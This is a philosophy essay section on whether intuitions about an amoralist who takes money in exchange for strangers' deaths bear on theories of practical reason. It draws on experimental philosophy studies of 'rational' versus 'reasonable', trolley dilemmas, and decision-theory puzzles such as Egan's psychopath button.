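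## What intuitions about these cases can show

A critic who says that the taker values strangers' lives too little has to explain how we know how much she should value them. Philosophers on both sides usually appeal to what seems obvious in cases like hers. Some readers find her wicked but perfectly rational, while others think she must be out of her mind. Nearly everyone thinks she ought not to take the money. People have drawn conclusions about practical reason from each of these reactions, but each inference depends on a further premise that they often leave unstated.

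### Three inferences with a missing premise

Foot and Williams both argued roughly that someone who takes the payoff seems wicked but not irrational, so there are no external reasons. This argument also needs the premise that anyone who ignores a strong external reason is irrational in the same sense in which the taker seems not to be. If "irrational" means incoherent, believers in external reasons can reject that premise, as Worsnip objected. If "not irrational" instead means that the taker responds well to all the reasons she has, the intuition is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

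The intuition that she plainly ought not to take the money refutes theories that tie reasons to desires only if two things are true. First, "ought" must describe the balance of her reasons. Someone who thinks that all reasons depend on desires can agree that she ought not to take the money, meaning that morality forbids it, and add that she has no reason to do what morality says. Second, it must be true that none of her desires supports refusing. Schroeder, who ties reasons to desires, hopes to show that everyone's desires support being moral. If he can, the intuition does not refute his theory.

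The intuition that the taker is irrational counts against a theory only if that theory is meant to detect the kind of fault we are reacting to. Expected utility theory assesses her choice by her own values, and by that standard she makes no mistake. If we object to the values themselves, we haven't found a counterexample to the theory. The intuition has more force against Gert's test of irrationality, which is meant to match what we ordinarily regard as irrational. If we still find the taker irrational after thinking carefully about her case, Gert's test has a problem.

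Two of these inferences start from opposite intuitions about the same woman. One group of readers may be mistaken about her, or the two groups may mean different things by "irrational" or be imagining her differently.

### What people hear in the word "rational"

Philosophers distinguish coherence from responding to reasons, but a reader unfamiliar with the distinction could mean something else by "rational". Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues investigated what people expect of a "rational" person and of a "reasonable" one in *Folk standards of sound judgment* (2020). Participants described both as thoughtful, calm and intelligent. They more often called rational people logical, analytical and unemotional, and reasonable people honest, kind and fair. They also thought reasonable people were less selfish.

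Participants predicted different behavior from reasonable people and rational people. In a Dictator Game, one player divides $10 with an anonymous stranger, who has to accept the division. Participants expected reasonable people to share between 7% and 20% more than rational people, depending on the experiment. In a Commons Dilemma, where people draw on a shared pool, they expected rational people to take 12% more than reasonable people. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, 303 of 387 participants thought a reasonable person would cooperate, but only 190 thought a rational person would.

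Participants also tended to want a rational agent to act for them in games, negotiations and legal disputes, and a reasonable agent to act for the other side. Grossmann and colleagues found similar differences between the two words in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian texts, and in experiments in Pakistan.

When a reader says that the taker isn't irrational, they may mean that she did well for herself. The payoff case encourages this reading because it gives an exact sum of money and an exact number of deaths. A later paper, *The reasonable, the rational, and the good*, proposes that people associate "rational" with rule-based, utility-focused reasoning about well-defined problems. Many people who would hesitate to call her irrational would readily call her unreasonable.

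The word "rational" seems to push people towards self-interest, but not very far. Nearly half the participants expected a rational person to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they can't all have taken "rational" to mean "selfish". In another experiment, people who had just recalled a rational action of their own gave away $3.96 of their $10 on average, compared with $4.28 for those who had recalled a reasonable one.

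Scientific American's *When "Reasonable" Trumps "Rational"*, which discusses this research, goes further than the participants did. It suggests that people may "choose to be irrational" when self-interest conflicts with their standard of reasonable behaviour. On that usage, someone who gives up $10 million to save ten strangers is irrational. Glaucon's onlookers thought much the same of a man who owned the ring and never used it.

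### The red and blue buttons

An argument that spread online in spring 2026 is a good public example of this usage. It was about a hypothetical case in which everyone in the world must privately press a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only the people who pressed red live.

Many people said red was obviously the rational choice, because anyone who presses it is certain to survive, and if everybody pressed it, nobody would die. People who favoured blue replied that some people are bound to press blue, out of kindness or confusion, and that every red vote makes it more likely that those people will die.

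Red is the better choice for someone who cares only about her own survival, because it never leaves her worse off than blue would and it saves her if blue loses. If she cares about anything else, this argument doesn't show that red is better.

Suppose instead that she values each stranger's life as much as her own. Her vote saves other people only if it is decisive, in which case it saves about four billion, half the world's population. If she presses blue and blue loses, she dies. If she thinks that every result from no blue votes to all blue votes is equally likely, her vote has about a one in eight billion chance of being decisive. Pressing blue then saves half a life on average and carries a one in two risk of losing her own, so the expected gain and loss are equal. If she thinks that the blue share will fall between 40% and 60%, with every result in that range equally likely, her vote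 is five times as likely to be decisive. Pressing blue then saves 2.5 lives on average for the same risk, which makes it clearly better by her values. It would still be better if she cared only a quarter as much about a stranger as about herself. If she is sure that the result won't be close, she should press red, since her vote won't help anyone.

Either button can therefore be rational under expected utility theory, depending on what a person values and what she expects others to do. People who called red the only rational choice usually assumed that a rational person tries to protect herself. Even if they were right about the buttons, that would do little to defend taking the payoff. Someone who presses red can hope that nobody will press blue, and can point out that the people at risk could have pressed red too. But the taker knows that the ten strangers will die, and they had no button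 to press.

### Whether readers believe the story

The payoff case stipulates that the taker knows taking the money is wrong and doesn't care. Surveys about a similar character suggest that many readers don't accept this stipulation.

In arguing against moral rationalism, Nichols asked 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has hurt and killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Nichols asked whether John really understands that it's wrong, and 85% of the students said yes. Nichols took this to count against Michael Smith's view that any practically rational person who judges an act wrong will have some motivation to avoid it.

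Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, repeated the survey word for word with 93 online workers, and only 48% said yes. Among 40 American college students, 50% did. Björnsson and colleagues also point out that the story never says that John is practically rational in Smith's sense, or that he has no motivation at all to avoid hurting people. Nobody asked the students in the original survey whether John was irrational, so even the original result leaves that question open.

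Björnsson and colleagues then wrote a more careful story. Anna is buying a phone, and the cashier shows her two identical ones at the same price. If she picks the left one, $20 will go to starving children. She thinks to herself that not picking it would be a typical example of what she classifies as "morally wrong", but she doesn't have the slightest desire to pick it. In one variation, she calls things wrong only because other people do. In two others, she is trying out a hunting rifle and shoots at a hiker or a motorcycle when she could just as easily have aimed at a cactus. The researchers asked some participants whether Anna understands that her choice is wrong, others whether she believes it, and, in the phone stories, others whether she herself thinks so. These are the percentages who said yes:

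| Story | Understands | Believes | Herself thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna ignores the charity phone | 76% | 46% | 49% |
| The same, but she only follows other people's use of "wrong" | 51% | 45% | 20% |
| She shoots the hiker | 58% | 37% | not asked |
| She shoots the motorcycle | 62% | 44% | not asked |

In the original phone story, changing one verb shifted responses by 30 percentage points. More than half the participants denied that Anna believes her choice is wrong, although she classifies it as wrong in the story. If readers of the payoff case react the same way to the woman who takes the payoff, some of them will instead imagine a woman who doesn't really understand what she is doing, or who only repeats what others say. They may then call her irrational because of a confusion that the case rules out.

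Other evidence makes it harder to say how common this is. In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund found surprisingly little support among laypeople for the best-known versions of the view that moral judgement must motivate. Björnsson and colleagues cite a survey of 102 specialist philosophers in which 45 accepted or leaned towards that view and 37 accepted or leaned towards the opposite one.

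Readers can also bring back the guilt and punishment that the case excludes. We have learned from experience that secrets come out and that people who do terrible things often suffer for it, and one sentence saying otherwise may not override that expectation. Someone who says "She'll never be able to enjoy that money" is judging a different case. We can check for this by adding that she lives to ninety in the house by the sea, enjoys almost every day of it, and dies in her sleep. If she then seems less irrational, we were probably relying on consequences that the case rules out.

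### Horror, death and money

People call appalling acts "insane" or "sick" without meaning to comment on the person's reasoning. Ten deaths are horrifying, so someone who takes the payoff may seem irrational partly because we want the harshest word available. But if we think that only people who understand what they are doing deserve blame, horror could also lead us to insist that a murderer is thinking clearly, so that we can blame him.

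Björnsson and colleagues suspected that something like this had affected answers about John, and tested for it. Participants were no more likely to say that Anna understood what she was doing when she killed a hiker than when she damaged a motorcycle. In a separate test with the phone story, people who blamed her more were no more likely to say that she understood. So the researchers rejected their suspicion. But they had asked about understanding, and horror could still affect whether people call someone irrational.

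Another way to look for an effect of horror is to replace the deaths with smaller losses. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2013) did this in *Your Money or Your Life*. They gave 546 people dilemmas about harming one person to save five, adapted from the earlier train dilemmas but with a coal trolley in a mine instead of the train. In some versions a man could pull a lever, and in others he had to push a large miner off a bridge. When lives were at stake, 85% said that pulling the lever wasn't wrong, but only 18% said this about pushing the miner. With broken legs instead of deaths, the figures were 89% and 28%. With rucksacks containing phones and laptops instead of people, they were 92% and 70%.

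In another invented story, a faulty camera is about to broadcast five naked sauna guests on the internet, which will cost each of them a £10,000 contract. A man called Peter could switch the broadcast to another sauna with one guest in it, or push a sixth person in front of the camera. Of those asked, 78% said that switching the broadcast wasn't wrong, and 33% said the same about pushing the person.

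People therefore distinguish the switch from the push even when nobody dies, so the distinction doesn't come only from horror at death. The difference does shrink when only property is at stake, so our reactions to deaths may not carry over unchanged to smaller losses. In these dilemmas, though, people weighed lives against lives or money against money, and Peter gained nothing. Gold and colleagues describe an experiment by John Mikhail that is closer to the payoff case. A train is about to destroy $5 million of new railway equipment, and a bystander can save it by diverting the train onto a track where it will kill a man. None of the participants thought diverting the train was permissible.

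None of these experiments tested whether anyone was irrational. Participants in the trolley and sauna studies said whether Peter's act was wrong and then whether he should do it, and their two answers didn't differ significantly in any of the 18 versions. This matters for anyone who argues from "she plainly ought not to take the money" to a conclusion about her reasons. If people use "should" much as they use "it would be right", their certainty that she shouldn't take the money may add nothing to their certainty that taking it is wrong. This evidence is limited because participants had just answered the question about wrongness, and Peter had no selfish reason that might have made the two answers differ.

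We can run a rough version of the test on ourselves by shrinking both sides of the payoff case. Suppose a woman takes $10 instead of preventing ten strangers from losing their laptops. The strangers still lose far more than she gains, but the story isn't horrifying. I would call her petty and selfish, and it wouldn't occur to me to call her irrational. This suggests that the taker in the original case seems irrational partly because the choice horrifies us, and not only because the loss is so much larger than the gain. A rationalist could answer that the reason to prevent ten deaths is also much stronger than the reason to save ten laptops, and that only a very strong reason makes it irrational to prefer one's own gain.

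How a story presents the victims also affects our intuitions. Gold and colleagues mention two cases from the philosopher Peter Unger. In one, a driver refuses to take a man with a bleeding leg to hospital because the blood would do $5,000 of damage to the car's upholstery, and the man loses his leg. In the other, someone ignores a charity's request for $100 that would save thirty children's lives. We think the driver's refusal is seriously wrong, but we don't find it intuitively wrong to ignore the charity. Unger concluded that such reactions are a poor guide to what matters. Someone who trusts both their sense that a person who takes the payoff is a monster and their sense that it's fine to throw away the charity's letter should at least ask what makes the cases different.

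### Reasons that are odd to mention

Schroeder gives a more specific warning about intuitions that someone has no reason to do something. In *Slaves of the Passions*, he asks whether there is a reason for you to eat your car. Your car contains iron, which your body needs, but it sounds absurd to say that you have a reason to eat it. We normally assume that someone who says there is a reason to do something thinks it's worth taking into account, so a reason that is far too weak to matter sounds like no reason at all.

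Schroeder suggests that we first say what the reason is and then add that it's a weak one. "Your car contains iron, though that's a terrible reason to eat it" sounds silly but no longer seems clearly false. When we feel sure that a person has *no* reason, we may only be noticing that it would be odd to mention one.

If nothing will persuade the taker, telling her that the ten deaths are a reason to refuse is pointless, and we may therefore mistake it for untrue. Years later, it would be natural to say to someone else, "Those deaths counted against it, and nobody could have got her to see it." Anyone who finds the claim about the deaths true when speaking to a third person, but hollow when speaking to her, has probably been responding to whether it is useful to say.

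Schroeder's warning has limits. People who think the deaths give the taker a reason to refuse usually think that reason is very strong, so they can't explain her case by comparing it to the iron in a car, which gives someone only a very weak reason to eat the car. And even if we are bad at detecting the absence of reasons, it doesn't follow that any particular reason exists. Williams could accept the warning and still rely on his longer argument, which starts from how reasons explain what people do.

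### Changing one feature at a time

We can learn more from an intuition if we change one feature of the case and see whether the intuition changes too.

Suppose the payoff harms the taker herself instead of ten strangers. If she accepts $10 million now, she will spend ten years in severe pain after she turns sixty. She knows this, but she doesn't now care what happens to her after sixty. Many people would call her irrational for accepting, although her attitudes are as coherent as they were in the original case. Anyone who agrees isn't using "irrational" to mean only "incoherent", so they can't show that the original taker isn't irrational just by pointing out that her attitudes are coherent.

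However, this change both makes the victim the same person as the beneficiary and makes the choice bad for her. So people who call this woman irrational, but not the taker, may think that we have a special reason to care about our own futures. Or they may just associate "rational" with self-interest, like the people who expected a rational player to keep more of the $10.

We can remove self-interest by considering a belief held against the evidence instead of a choice, such as the belief that the earth is flat. A flat-earther harms nobody, gains nothing and has nothing to feel guilty about. If he still seems irrational, neither self-interest nor imagined guilt can explain why. The comparison is relevant to the person who takes the payoff only if the ten deaths are a reason for her to refuse it.

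Worsnip's example of Ben, a conscientious meat-eater, bears on whether the taker seems rational *because* nothing she cares about gives her a reason to refuse, as Williams's theory would suggest. Ben cares about doing right but misjudges what that requires. Worsnip thinks the sense in which Ben isn't irrational is at least as clear as the sense in which an amoralist isn't. If so, a person can seem rational while ignoring a reason that even Williams would say he has.

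Many readers think Ben is right about meat, which complicates the comparison. We can fix this by giving Ben's attitude to the other disputed character in the payoff case, who thinks taking the money is permissible. Suppose she would give up anything to avoid doing wrong, but has convinced herself, on poor grounds, that nobody owes strangers anything. She takes the $10 million with a clear conscience. I find her about as irrational as the taker, or slightly more so, because she has reasoned badly about something that matters to her.

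A follower of Williams could reply that she is like the man who mistakes petrol for gin. He acts sensibly given his false belief, and if he had ignored a warning label, we would blame him for the belief and not for the drinking. This reasonably explains why her choice doesn't seem irrational. But if it is right, someone can have a strong reason to refuse the money, ignore that reason, and still seem rational in taking the money. So the fact that the taker seems rational doesn't show that she has no such reason.

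### Fixing the agent's values

Decision theorists also test their theories against intuitions about strange choices, and they have a better method. In a well-known case Andy Egan published in 2007, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. He also very strongly prefers living in a world with psychopaths to dying.

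The case is a problem for causal decision theory, which tells us to choose the act whose *effects* we expect to be best. Suppose Paul assigns 10 to surviving in a world without psychopaths, 0 to leaving things as they are, and −100 to his own death. Before he decides, he thinks there is a 5% chance that he is a psychopath. Pressing the button won't turn him into one, so the theory uses that figure:

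0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

This is better than 0, so he should press. But pressing would be strong evidence that he *is* a psychopath. If it would raise his estimate to 95%, the expected value of pressing becomes:

0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5

Most people think that Paul would be irrational to press. This is evidence against causal decision theory because his ranking of the outcomes is part of the case, so we don't have to decide whether death is bad for him or how much he should dislike psychopaths. If pressing still seems irrational, the mistake must be in his beliefs or in how he gets from his beliefs and preferences to a choice.

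Even here the intuition doesn't settle the matter. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents*, notes that the case depends on a connection between rational choice and rational credence (how confident one should be). As Paul becomes inclined to press, he should become more confident that he is a psychopath, and causal decision theory's advice will change. Ahmed (2014), in *Push the Button*, argues that if the intuition about such cases is right, preferences must violate transitivity in another case. Ahmed finds that unacceptable and so keeps causal decision theory. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that considering risk aversion may make the case less troubling for the theory's defenders. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argues that we can make sense of our intuitions by considering our uncertainty about which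 decision theory is correct.

Moral horror could also distort the intuition, since Paul would be killing a very large number of people. A cleaner version would use a button that fines every careless person and that only a careless person would press.

A button puzzle by Reed Richter shows how easily we can misidentify what seems crazy about a choice, even when the payoffs are fixed. You and another person sit in separate rooms, each with a button. If you both push, you each get €10. If only one of you pushes, you each get €100. If neither pushes, you each lose €1,000. Most people feel that it would be crazy not to push. But if the chance that the other person will push is *z*, pushing is worth 100 − 90*z* on average and not pushing is worth 1,100*z* − 1,000, so not pushing is better if you are more than about 92% sure that the other person will push. Schwarz, in *Ah, sh, push it!*, tentatively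 concludes that someone who doesn't push is either choosing badly or has strange beliefs. The choice may be right given those beliefs, and what seems crazy is being so sure that the other person will push.

The same thing can happen with values. When we read the payoff case, most of us supply our own concern for the victims. If we would subtract 50 for each death, as the second person did in the earlier example, then taking the money would be a terrible mistake *for us*, as expected utility theory implies. But the taker subtracts only 0.1. If she still seems irrational when we keep that figure in mind, we are objecting to the figure, which may be a good objection, and not to the rule she follows in choosing.

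To test the rule, we would need a case in which following it would be a mistake for someone whose values we have fixed. We could suppose that the taker, who subtracts only 0.1 for each death, leaves the money and lets the ten live. By her own values she is 9 worse off, so under the theory her refusal is a mistake. Most of us would be relieved and wouldn't call her irrational. But we would probably also suspect that she cared about the ten more than 0.1 per death implies. If we insist that she didn't, and that she wanted the money just as much as before, it is hard to understand why she left it.
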